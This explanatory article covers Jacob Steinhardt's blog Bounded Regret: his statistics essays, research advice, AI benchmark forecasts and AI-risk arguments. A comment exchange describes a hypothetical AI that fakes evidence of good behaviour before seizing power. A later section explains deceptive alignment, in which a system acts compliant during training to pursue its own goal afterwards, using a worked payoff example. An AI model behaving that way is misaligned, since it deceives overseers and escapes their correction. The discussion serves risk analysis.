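# History and development of Jacob Steinhardt's blog Bounded Regret

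## What is Bounded Regret, and what came before it?

Bounded Regret is the blog of Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of its posts are about what future AI systems will be able to do and how people might keep them safe. Steinhardt also posts technical notes and advice on doing research.

Steinhardt did his PhD at Stanford, where he worked with the computer scientist Percy Liang. His thesis was on robust learning, which studies algorithms that still give good answers when some of the data is wrong or an attacker has tampered with it. He wrote on his Stanford page that he would join Berkeley's statistics faculty in fall 2019, and that before then he would spend time at OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker he already consulted for part-time. In the podcast episode *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*,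 the AI company Imbue introduced him as an assistant professor and listed his interests as robustness, alignment and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measured objective without doing what its designers wanted. He later co-founded Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight.

As a PhD student at Stanford, Steinhardt kept two other blogs, which he described as "an expository blog" and a daily research log. The log was already somewhat out of date by the end of his PhD. The expository blog was running by February 2014, when he copied an essay from it to LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI. The earliest known dated post on Bounded Regret, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, appeared on 18 August 2021 and discusses forecasts that his research group had commissioned. The site's logo files date from the same month. Bounded Regret therefore succeeded the PhD-era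 blog, about two years after Steinhardt moved to Berkeley.

### Regret

Regret is a term from online learning, the study of algorithms that make one prediction after another and learn the outcome each time. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the learner picks aₜ in round t and the loss from a choice a in that round is ℓₜ(a), then the regret after T rounds is

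R(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)

For example, suppose you bet on five horse races with three tipsters to advise you, and each wrong bet costs $1 while a right one costs nothing. You lose $3. Following tipster A throughout would have cost $1, tipster B $2 and tipster C $4. Your regret is $3 − $1 = $2, or 40 cents a race. Regret compares your loss only with that of following the best single tipster throughout, not with that of a clairvoyant, who would have lost nothing. A bound on regret is a guarantee that this gap will stay below some figure, whichever horses win.

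### The essays on statistics

Regret was central to the longest of Steinhardt's early essays, which came out of a dispute about the foundations of statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior (a probability for each hypothesis before seeing the data) and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A frequentist uses no prior and asks how well a method performs across the situations it might face, often in the worst case. Steinhardt started out as a convinced Bayesian, and one of his first and most-viewed blog posts argued for that view. By October 2012, when he wrote *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, he had come to see both kinds of methods as tools to choose between depending on the problem.

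One commenter objected to the worst-case reasoning. Analysts of the worst case often imagine an adversary who can read the code of a deterministic algorithm but cannot see the random numbers of a randomised one. Randomness then looks valuable, on this view, only because the analyst has set up an unfair contest. The commenter also leaned on Cox's theorem, by which any system of degrees of belief that meets certain consistency conditions reduces to ordinary probability. (A reader of Steinhardt's next essay pointed out that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern had published counterexamples to that theorem.)

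The next essay, *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (Steinhardt, 2014), was deliberately one-sided. It listed eleven "myths" in favour of Bayesian methods and attacked each. Two of the targets were theorems. One was the Dutch book argument, which holds that a person whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together lose money for certain. Steinhardt answered that he would rather match reality than be consistent, much as a trader with profitable code has little reason to check that no subset of the trades loses money. The other was the complete class theorem, which holds that for every non-Bayesian decision rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every possible world. He replied that the theorem does not show which Bayesian rule to use, and that many Bayesian rules are terrible.

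Steinhardt's main positive argument came from online learning. Bayesians often complained that frequentist methods need strong assumptions, such as that data points are independent draws from one distribution. Steinhardt pointed out that regret bounds hold without such assumptions. For example, a bettor who sees everyone else's bets before each race can, after a fairly small number of races, do almost as well as the best of a billion other people.

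The standard method behind such guarantees starts every tipster at the same weight and splits your stake among them in proportion to their weights. After each race, it shrinks the weight of every tipster who lost money, by a factor that depends on the size of the loss. With n tipsters, T races and losses between $0 and $1 a race, a suitable factor keeps total regret below √(T ln n / 2). For a billion tipsters and 1,000 races, the factor cuts a weight by about a third for each dollar lost, and the bound is about $102, or 10 cents a race. Over 10,000 races, it falls to about 3 cents a race. A billion tipsters is manageable because their number enters the bound only through its logarithm. Splitting the stake also removes any need for random choices, so the complaint about hidden random numbers does not apply to this guarantee.

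Steinhardt then applied the same idea to the family of all computer programs, penalizing longer programs so that the learner needs more data to compete with them. He also compared the two schools' assumptions. The frequentist assumes that at least one model in a chosen family has small error, and promises to do nearly as well as that model. The Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior, and promises to do at least as well as anyone. Steinhardt thought that the Bayesian assumption was almost never true, and that Bayesian methods, when they work, must therefore rely on some other assumption that nobody has written down.

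Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had done much to popularise Bayesian reasoning on LessWrong, replied in the comments that Steinhardt had missed the point. He saw Bayesianism as a background theory of knowledge rather than a set of algorithms, and thought that a frequentist algorithm that works should have a Bayesian explanation. He would change his mind only if Bayesian rules gave the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior. Steinhardt's example was instead about computing time. The task was to recover a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a few weighted sums. If 10 entries in 1,000 are non-zero, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place them, and an exact Bayesian calculation has to consider them all. A frequentist method that penalises the sum of the absolute values finds the answer quickly when the weights are random. Yudkowsky did not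 dispute that the method would work, but he did not think a fast algorithm counted against a theory of knowledge.

His stronger objection was about changes of context. Suppose that a self-improving AI aims at smiles and has always produced them by making people happy. Once it is clever enough, it fakes the evidence of good behaviour, and when it has the power, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. A guarantee based on its record would be of no use. Steinhardt doubted that an agent of near-human intelligence would fail in this way, though another commenter answered that people very often make mistakes when the context changes. Steinhardt also sketched a remedy, in which the AI can always query its programmers for a small fixed penalty and does so whenever it is more than trivially uncertain. He observed that a Bayesian has the same problem and merely gives the disastrous hypothesis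 a low prior probability.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. The bound above holds when the loss in any one round is limited and there are more rounds to recover in. An AI that waits for a chance to do catastrophic harm violates both conditions, and a small average regret does not protect against a single fatal round.

### Mis-specified models and human values

In June 2015 Steinhardt published *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, his first long essay on AI safety. A year later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. He connected his work in statistics most closely to his concerns about AI in a blog post that the Alignment Forum republished in 2018.

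Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* starts from the fact that machine learning is good at predicting what people can observe, such as the label on an image. But people often want to know about a latent variable, which nobody observes, such as the effect of an untried policy or what a person values. A model that predicts the observations well may still be wrong about the latent variable. This risk is greatest when the model is mis-specified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data.

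He illustrated this with a straight line fitted to a curve. Suppose the curve is y = x² and the data have no noise. If the data points are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best-fitting line is y = x − 1/6, with a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the best-fitting line has a slope of 5. Both lines fit their own data well, with a typical error of about 0.07. At x = 10, where the true value is 100, the first line gives about 10 and the second about 44.

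More data would not help, because a million further points between 0 and 1 would only fix the estimated slope more firmly at 1. This is how mis-specification differs from overfitting, where a model with too little data fits the noise and more data solves the problem. Here there is no true slope, and the estimate depends on where the data came from.

Steinhardt argued that the problem remains even when the latent variable is something real, such as a person's preferences. An economist might model drink purchases by assuming that each buyer has a utility for each drink, then estimate those utilities from sales. But the variable labeled "utility" may not match the buyer's actual utility. If buyers prefer cold drinks on warm days and the data don't include temperature, the model may attribute the preference to something else that correlates with warm weather, or treat buyers as less decided than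 they are.

Suppose a buyer chooses the cold drink nine times in ten on warm days and one time in ten on cool days. In a common choice model, the difference in utility between two drinks is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, which here is +2.2 on warm days and −2.2 on cool ones. If the data contain equal numbers of warm and cool days, the buyer takes the cold drink half the time, and a model that ignores the weather fits a difference of zero. The economist concludes that the buyer is indifferent, although the buyer has a clear preference every day. If nine days in ten were warm, the economist would instead find a clear preference for cold drinks, with a difference of 1.5.

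The stakes are higher when the buyer is a person whose values an AI is supposed to learn. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, which requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions. If the assumption is that people choose what is best for them, a smoker who wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes appears to value smoking above health, and an AI acting on that conclusion would supply more cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans discussed inverse reinforcement learning in a follow-up post. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a later paper, starts from the same concern that real human behaviour is much more complex than any of the standard models of it, which may cause systematic errors.

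A commenter on the republished post objected that an AI capable of learning human values would try curves other than a straight line and soon settle on the quadratic. This is a fair reply to the quadratic example but a weaker one to the smoker example, because the smoker's purchases fit equally well with a love of smoking and with an unwanted craving. Observing more purchases of the same sort would not show which explanation is right. The modeller has to assume something about human weakness, and if that assumption is wrong, the model is mis-specified again. Another reader wondered whether a correct model of human preferences was possible at all without modelling every neuron.

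Steinhardt's own proposal was to judge a model by its predictions across many situations that could have arisen, not only the one that supplied the data. The line with slope 1 would fail this test once x reached 2. He called this approach counterfactual reasoning and admitted that it was unclear how to train a system for it, since nobody observes the situations that did not happen. A commenter with a background in causal statistics did not see how counterfactuals get around mis-specification. They do not do so as a training method, at least not yet, but the proposal is more convincing as a standard for evaluation. Steinhardt said he would be happy to pay for good benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems for comparing AI systems) that required such reasoning.

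### How to order research tasks

*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018), which Steinhardt posted on his homepage on 28 December 2018, is about how he worked rather than about statistics. He reported that he had made little progress for over a year before adopting the approach in the essay, and had then finished a project every four months on average, though he noted that other changes had also contributed. He expected the approach to at least double the productivity of readers who did not already work in a similar way, but his report covers only his own experience.

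The essay is about projects with several parts, all of which must succeed. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, and often hit an obstacle in the hard part that made the earlier work worthless. Starting with the hardest part is not always right either, since a part can be hard because it is slow rather than likely to fail. His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

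In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard task takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. Doing the easy task first gives a 10% chance of saving the 240 minutes of the hard one, or 24 minutes on average. Doing the hard task first gives a 60% chance of saving 30 minutes, or 18 on average, so the easy task should go first.

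Now suppose that a task has the same chance of failing in each minute of work. A task of length t with success probability p then has a failure rate of −ln(p)/t, and the task with the higher rate should go first. The easy task has a rate of 0.0035 per minute and the hard task 0.0038, so the hard task should go first instead.

Changing the order saves little time. When failures show only at the end, the better order takes 246 minutes on average and the worse one 252. When they can show at any time, the two orders take about 169 and 170 minutes. Finding out about failure early saves far more, well over an hour, which supports what Steinhardt went on to recommend. He advised looking for a quick way to learn whether each part of a project is feasible before carrying out any part. A researcher who needs a large dataset can first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. A researcher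 with one troublesome component can substitute a version that cheats, for instance by using the test answers, to see how well the whole system could possibly perform.

He was also wary of concluding too much from a failed experiment. One failed attempt has perhaps tested 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so he thought researchers should ask why it failed before giving up on the idea.

Later work supports the rule in the simplest case. Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc (2026) showed that when each of two components gets a single attempt, the one with the higher probability of failure per unit of cost should come first. With Steinhardt's figures, that is again the easy task. The same comparison applies to any two neighbouring tasks in a longer list, so any number of tasks can be sorted by this ratio without checking every possible ordering, which Steinhardt had thought necessary. But if people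 can explore the components gradually, a lack of success slowly changes their beliefs about what is feasible, and Smirnov and colleagues found that where to start and when to switch are then no longer obvious.

### Technical and practical posts since 2021

Steinhardt continued this kind of writing on Bounded Regret alongside his posts on forecasting and risk. On LessWrong, where he posts as jsteinhardt, he linked to a two-part round-up of papers from early 2022 on 14 and 21 April of that year. "How fast can we perform a forward pass?" followed on 10 June. In a forward pass, a neural network processes an input once to produce an output, and the time this takes limits how fast an AI system can work.

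He also addressed this question in some of his replies in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong's archive of his comments. Asked why speed mattered, he answered that if future AI systems do research and development, it matters how quickly they do it. In another reply, he defended an analysis in which various inefficiencies reduce a graphics chip's usage to around 40% of its capacity, but never to as low as 10%. He estimated that running an AI system another four times faster would leave room for only an eighth as many copies, halving the total amount of work done.

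"Principles for Productive Group Meetings", which appeared on LessWrong on 22 March 2023, is again about how to do research, but for a group instead of a single researcher. "Augmenting Statistical Models with Natural Language Parameters", from 20 September 2024, returns to statistics and describes models in which some parameters are phrases in ordinary language.

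## What did the blog forecast about AI, and how accurate was it?

The first forecasts on Bounded Regret came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Steinhardt's research group commissioned these predictions of AI progress in 2021, and he discussed them in "Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting". The forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Steinhardt then began publishing his own forecasts, which were more accurate. In 2023 he tried to predict what AI systems would be like in 2030.

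### The Hypermind contest

The contest had six questions, each with $5,000 in prizes. Two concerned the computing power that different countries and organisations would use. The other four asked for the best score that any AI system would have reached on a benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were:

- MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests, which Steinhardt's own group had released.
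- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level.
- Something Something v2, a test of recognising what happens in short videos.
- CIFAR-10 robust accuracy, which measures how often a system still labels small photographs correctly after an attacker has altered them to mislead it.

Forecasters gave a probability distribution for each answer, and the payoffs were close to a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by stating the probabilities they believe. A simple example is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If you think an event is 70% likely, your expected score is 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

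At the time, the best systems scored 6.9% on MATH. Forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The forecasts surprised Steinhardt, who had expected the problems to stay hard for some time and thought most people would get fewer than half of them right. If the trend continued, systems would reach 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me". He raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years.

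He scored the first year's forecasts in July 2022, in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Within the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The 2022 score on MATH came within two points of the forecast for 2025. It was achieved by Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical writing, and Google published it on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the 2022 result would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing affected only the first year, though, because their forecast for 2023 was 21%, still far below Minerva's score.

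Steinhardt concluded that AI capabilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected and safety more slowly, which he found somewhat worrying. The evidence about safety was thin because it came from a single benchmark, where the result was less than four points below the forecast and inside the forecast interval. The following year he scored only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, so he did not check whether the gap persisted.

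Steinhardt also thought that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters. He had been more surprised than the forecasters were, and his students considered him more optimistic about progress than most of the field. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. His view is plausible but hard to check, because few researchers had written down their predictions. *Language models surprised us*, a later account of the same forecasts, found no similar advance predictions from others in the field.

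The forecasters may have been bad at the job. Steinhardt calculated that the prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be, so forecasters who were very unsure could not always show it. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of width.) He thought there was a 40% chance that wider forecasts would have brought the MMLU result inside the 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

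Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, to predict the 2026 score on MATH, with no limits on the width of the prediction. The score of 50.3%, reached four years earlier, was at about the 75th percentile of that prediction. The interface therefore does not explain the miss on MATH, though it may explain the one on MMLU. Steinhardt later said that the Hypermind forecasters had not seemed very good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough, but that the more skilled forecasters he consulted were also surprised.

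One reader thought everyone should have been less certain from the start, because few people had yet tried to build systems for MATH and scores on a new benchmark can jump. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader admitted that they had made no such forecast in advance.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts

Steinhardt had urged researchers to register predictions, and in July 2022 he registered his own. He and his group spent an hour forecasting performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023, and he published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

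One method was to extend the trend. He put the past gain on MATH at 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85% by June 2023. But progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a big early jump, so he guessed that it would continue at 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%. (The scores and dates he listed work out at about 2.7 points a month, which would have given 70%.)

Steinhardt also made a forecast by listing possible improvements. Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. The correct answer was among 256 attempts much more often than it was the most common one, so Steinhardt thought a better way of choosing could easily add 8 points, and perhaps 25. More training on mathematics might add another 5. If a large organisation made a serious attempt, he expected a gain of 21 points, which again gave a forecast of 71%.

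Steinhardt also estimated the chance of a year without significant progress on the MATH benchmark. Leading language models had appeared at a rate of about 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. The same calculation for large projects on mathematics, at 1.1 a year, gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised this to 12% because the two were probably positively correlated and because developers might not test a new model on MATH.

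Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH was 71%, which he raised to 73% after seeing a median of 74% on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. His median for MMLU was 82%. Hypermind's medians at the time were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU. He thought Hypermind's MMLU forecast was too low, since a model that merely combined the strengths of two existing ones would score 74.2%.

In June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. The MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's distribution, even though Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read his post. They did better on MATH, where the result fell within their fairly narrow forecast range.

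Steinhardt checked his reasoning as well as his numbers. Both records came from GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, with some further training for the MATH record. He attributed about 11 points of the MATH gain to a larger and better-trained model and 8 to practice on worked solutions. He subtracted 1 point because the further training used less mathematical text than Minerva's. He had predicted most of these factors, but had forgotten that new models would have more training data and could be worse than their predecessors in some respects.

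Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, slightly ahead of himself. The AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came third, the tournament's superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) fourth, and Hypermind last. In the tournament, the experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds. Two results are very few for ranking five groups. The tournament also had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users expected a year later, even though Metaculus was one of the groups he was ranking.

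Later results supported his ranking of the tournament's two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that experts had given the actual outcomes on MATH and MMLU probabilities of 21.4% and 25%, while superforecasters had given them only 9.3% and 7.2%.

### The outcomes for 2024 and 2025

The official follow-up, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), was still unresolved in October 2025, but other records show roughly what happened. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result by 1 January 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public list of test scores that stopped being updated in July 2025, lists the company's o3 model at 98.1% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

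| MATH, June of | Hypermind (2021) | Metaculus (July 2022) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | 94.8% (by the end of the year) |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | 98.1% (on the subset) |

The Hypermind forecast that seemed bold to Steinhardt in 2021 was about 46 points too low. On MMLU, o3 scored 93.3%, almost exactly the 93% Metaculus users had predicted three years earlier.

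Forecasters have since come closer on some harder benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the forecast was still too low, at 62% against a result of 82%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster reported that a mid-January prediction of the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative by early March.

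### What GPT-2030 would look like

On 7 June 2023 Steinhardt posted *What will GPT-2030 look like*, which describes a hypothetical 2030 language model he called GPT2030. He thought people usually predict AI by taking current systems and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. He preferred to measure how fast AI had been improving, extend that rate, and adjust for reasons to expect a slowdown or speed-up.

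Steinhardt's estimate of how many copies of a model could run at once is an example of his method. A company needs many chips to train a model, and it can then use them to run the model. The amount of work it can get done therefore depends on how much more computing the model takes to train than to run.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computation could produce about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt estimated that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, 9 × 10¹¹ tokens would take a person 1.8 billion minutes, or 3,400 years, to think.

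From two projections, he estimated that training a leading model in 2030 would take 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-3. The amount of work does not grow that fast, because bigger models also cost more to run. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, the best size of the model grows with the square root of the budget. The work that the budget could pay for then also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the rule recommends for its budget, which adds another factor of four:

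3,400 years × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.5 million years

But developers might run out of good text, so he lowered the 180 to about 100. He published an estimate of 1.8 million years of work, with a middle range of 0.4 to 10 million. The factors he gave multiply to 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with that range. The estimate counts years of thinking day and night, so it equals nearly 8 million working years of 2,000 hours.

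He expected each copy to work at five times human speed, so that the 1.8 million years of work would take 2.4 months. The speed estimate relied more on judgement. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly his figure for a person. He spent more than ten hours with the data on chips and model sizes, but remained very uncertain whether better hardware would outweigh the slowdown from larger models. He chose five times partly because he thought any further speed would be of little practical use. A commenter on *What will GPT-2030 look like* later noted that a newer version of GPT-4 had reached about 3,000 tokens a minute, six times human speed, soon after its release, before slowing to about 1,200.

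Steinhardt's predictions for mathematics now look too cautious. He expected GPT2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. Given five random theorems from a combinatorics journal, he thought it had a 50% chance of proving more of them, and faster, than the median professor in a university's mathematics faculty. He also cited a median Metaculus forecast of 2028 for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, according to OpenAI's "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", published that month. Proving the conjecture was much harder than proving a typical published theorem, and it happened more than three years before 2030.

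Steinhardt was also too cautious about autonomy. His very rough guess was that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) estimated that public models complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. The two measures differ, because METR's estimate is for a 50% success rate on mostly software tasks, not reliable work of every kind. But METR found that the task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours before the end of 2028.

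A commenter had anticipated this in 2023, arguing that if GPT2030 would greatly accelerate AI research, a 2027 model would already accelerate it substantially, so the predicted abilities would arrive before 2030. Steinhardt's method allows for such adjustments, but he made none for this effect. He later built risk scenarios on GPT2030, so errors in its timing affect those scenarios too.

### The historical rate of catastrophes

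In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt turned from benchmarks to events that kill a large share of humanity. He argued that stories are a poor guide to such risks because most are too specific to be probable. So he wrote a program to collect death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each toll by the world population at the time.

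Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, so the chance of such an event is about 2% a year. Steinhardt found that the probability of events at least this large was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of people killed. An event that kills 10% is therefore a tenth as likely, at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. He expected AI to add another 10 percentage points to that.

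The historical estimate rests on few events and uneven records. The number of recorded catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Steinhardt suspected that earlier ones were missing from the lists, because even recorded famines increased, although better farming should have made them rarer. He also considered whether the number of catastrophes might track economic growth rather than time. That would imply far more catastrophes per decade now, since the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between year 0 and 1900, but he did not see that in the data.

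Steinhardt based the extra 10 points for AI on a comparison with past causes of catastrophe, not on this calculation. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, as new diseases do, and AI systems might coordinate and seek power, as armies do. His success at forecasting benchmark results is little reason to trust the number, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

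### Forecasting with language models

Steinhardt also worked on using AI to make forecasts. In 2022 his group released Autocast, a benchmark of questions about future events. At the time, models did much worse on it than people, but he pointed out that the same had been true of the MATH benchmark a year earlier.

In 2024 Danny Halawi, Steinhardt and colleagues published "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models". Their system searches for news articles about a question, uses language models to reason about them and make forecasts, then averages the forecasts. They tested it on questions from after the models' training data ended, so the answers could not have been in that data. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on sites such as Metaculus. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the system closed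 about 70% of the gap between that baseline and the human crowd.

The remaining gap has since nearly closed. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, placed bots ahead of the general public but still behind the best human forecasters. Wilson (December 2026), in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", then reported a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

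## What does the blog argue about AI risk and how to reduce it?

Steinhardt argues that as AI systems get larger, they will develop abilities and faults that nobody planned, and that researchers can predict some of these early enough to prevent harm. He set out the general argument in 2022 and applied it to deception and other specific risks in 2023. Since 2024 he has focused on building tools for inspecting AI systems.

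### More Is Different for AI

In January and February 2022 Steinhardt published a series called *More Is Different for AI*. Its title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce something qualitatively new.

Steinhardt contrasted two approaches to AI safety, which he called Engineering and Philosophy. People who take the first, which most machine learning researchers favour, study existing systems and extend the trends they see. People who take the second reason about much more advanced systems, often through thought experiments. On AI and the law, for instance, someone taking the first approach might ask how to regulate self-driving cars, while someone taking the second might ask whether using AI in court decisions could undermine liberal democracy. Steinhardt thought most of his field relied about 95% on data and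 5% on philosophy. He recommended something closer to half and half, and put himself at 70–30.

Steinhardt distrusted trends because of emergence, in which a quantitative increase in scale produces a qualitative change. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives examples. GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to learn that way, and only the larger versions did it well. In another example, small networks learned their training problems perfectly within 1,000 steps but failed on new ones. After about 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

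Steinhardt counted four such shifts, in about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that trends would break more and more often. Four cases are weak evidence for this, and he admitted that he had probably favoured recent ones.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose later raised a more basic objection in a guest post on the blog. She cited a re-analysis in which supposedly sudden abilities grew gradually and predictably under suitable metrics. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit, the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement looks sudden because the test gives no credit for partly correct answers.

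This objection weakens only part of Steinhardt's case. He reserved the term "phase transition" for sharp changes, so a gradual change can still be emergent. Anyone who relies on the sum also needs all ten digits to be correct. But he also argued that new failures might appear too quickly for developers to wait and fix them afterwards. That argument is less convincing if a better metric would have given a warning, although somebody would have to find the metric in time.

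If trends are unreliable, forecasters need other reference points, which Steinhardt called anchors. He discussed three in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022). The obvious one is current AI systems, but they lack the abilities that will emerge later. The second is humans. Comparing AI with humans can show which abilities may be missing, such as planning over months, but it can also lead people to assume that AI will resemble humans. The third is an ideal optimiser, which always takes the action that best achieves its goal. Thinking about one can reveal risks that the other anchors miss. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI that is told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt thought that people who rely on this anchor tend to be too pessimistic, because they pay too little attention to how neural networks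 learn.

In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as brains and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans 0.3. He explained in a comment that humans are a single data point and that people's intuitions about AI already rely heavily on them.

### Deceptive alignment

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt worked through a thought experiment about an AI system whose goal differs from the reward its developers use in training. If the system pursues its own goal immediately, training will change the system. If it can plan ahead, it does better to act as the developers want until training ends, and then pursue its own goal. This behavior is called deceptive alignment.

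For example, suppose training lasts 100 rounds and is followed by 10,000 rounds of use. The system gains a point for each round in which it pursues its own goal, but training would remove the goal after ten such rounds. Acting at once earns 10 points, while waiting until training ends earns 10,000. However, the argument depends on the system being patient. If each round counts for 5% less than the one before, acting at once is worth 8 points and waiting only 0.1.

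Steinhardt at first found the scenario "pretty crazy and implausible". On reflection, he attributed this reaction mainly to current systems being bad at long-term planning, which could change. He still doubted that events would follow the scenario exactly, because a system that shares its developers' goals does just as well in training as a deceptive one, and because most agents, including humans, do not maximise any explicit reward. But he did not find these doubts very reassuring, because nobody knew which kind of system training would produce. He concluded that researchers should supervise what happens inside a model as well as its outputs.

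Steinhardt's model for handling such risks was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. The pile would do nothing with 56 layers, but with 57 and nobody controlling it, it would kill everyone nearby within two hours. Fermi knew from theory and careful measurement where the threshold was, and he had cadmium rods to slow the reaction. Steinhardt wrote that AI developers have no equivalent of the measurements or the rods.

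He thought they could develop them by experiment. In the final post of the series, "Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far", he pointed out that slightly altered inputs had fooled every type of neural network he knew of since 2013, despite major changes in how people built them. Biologists had likewise learned a great deal about human genetics from viruses that infect bacteria. He also expected networks to handle unfamiliar situations fairly sensibly, rating them about 8 on a scale from 0 (randomly) to 10 (exactly as intended). If so, doing what people want would be one of the few natural ways for a network to generalise, and good tools for looking inside the network might provide enough information to select it.

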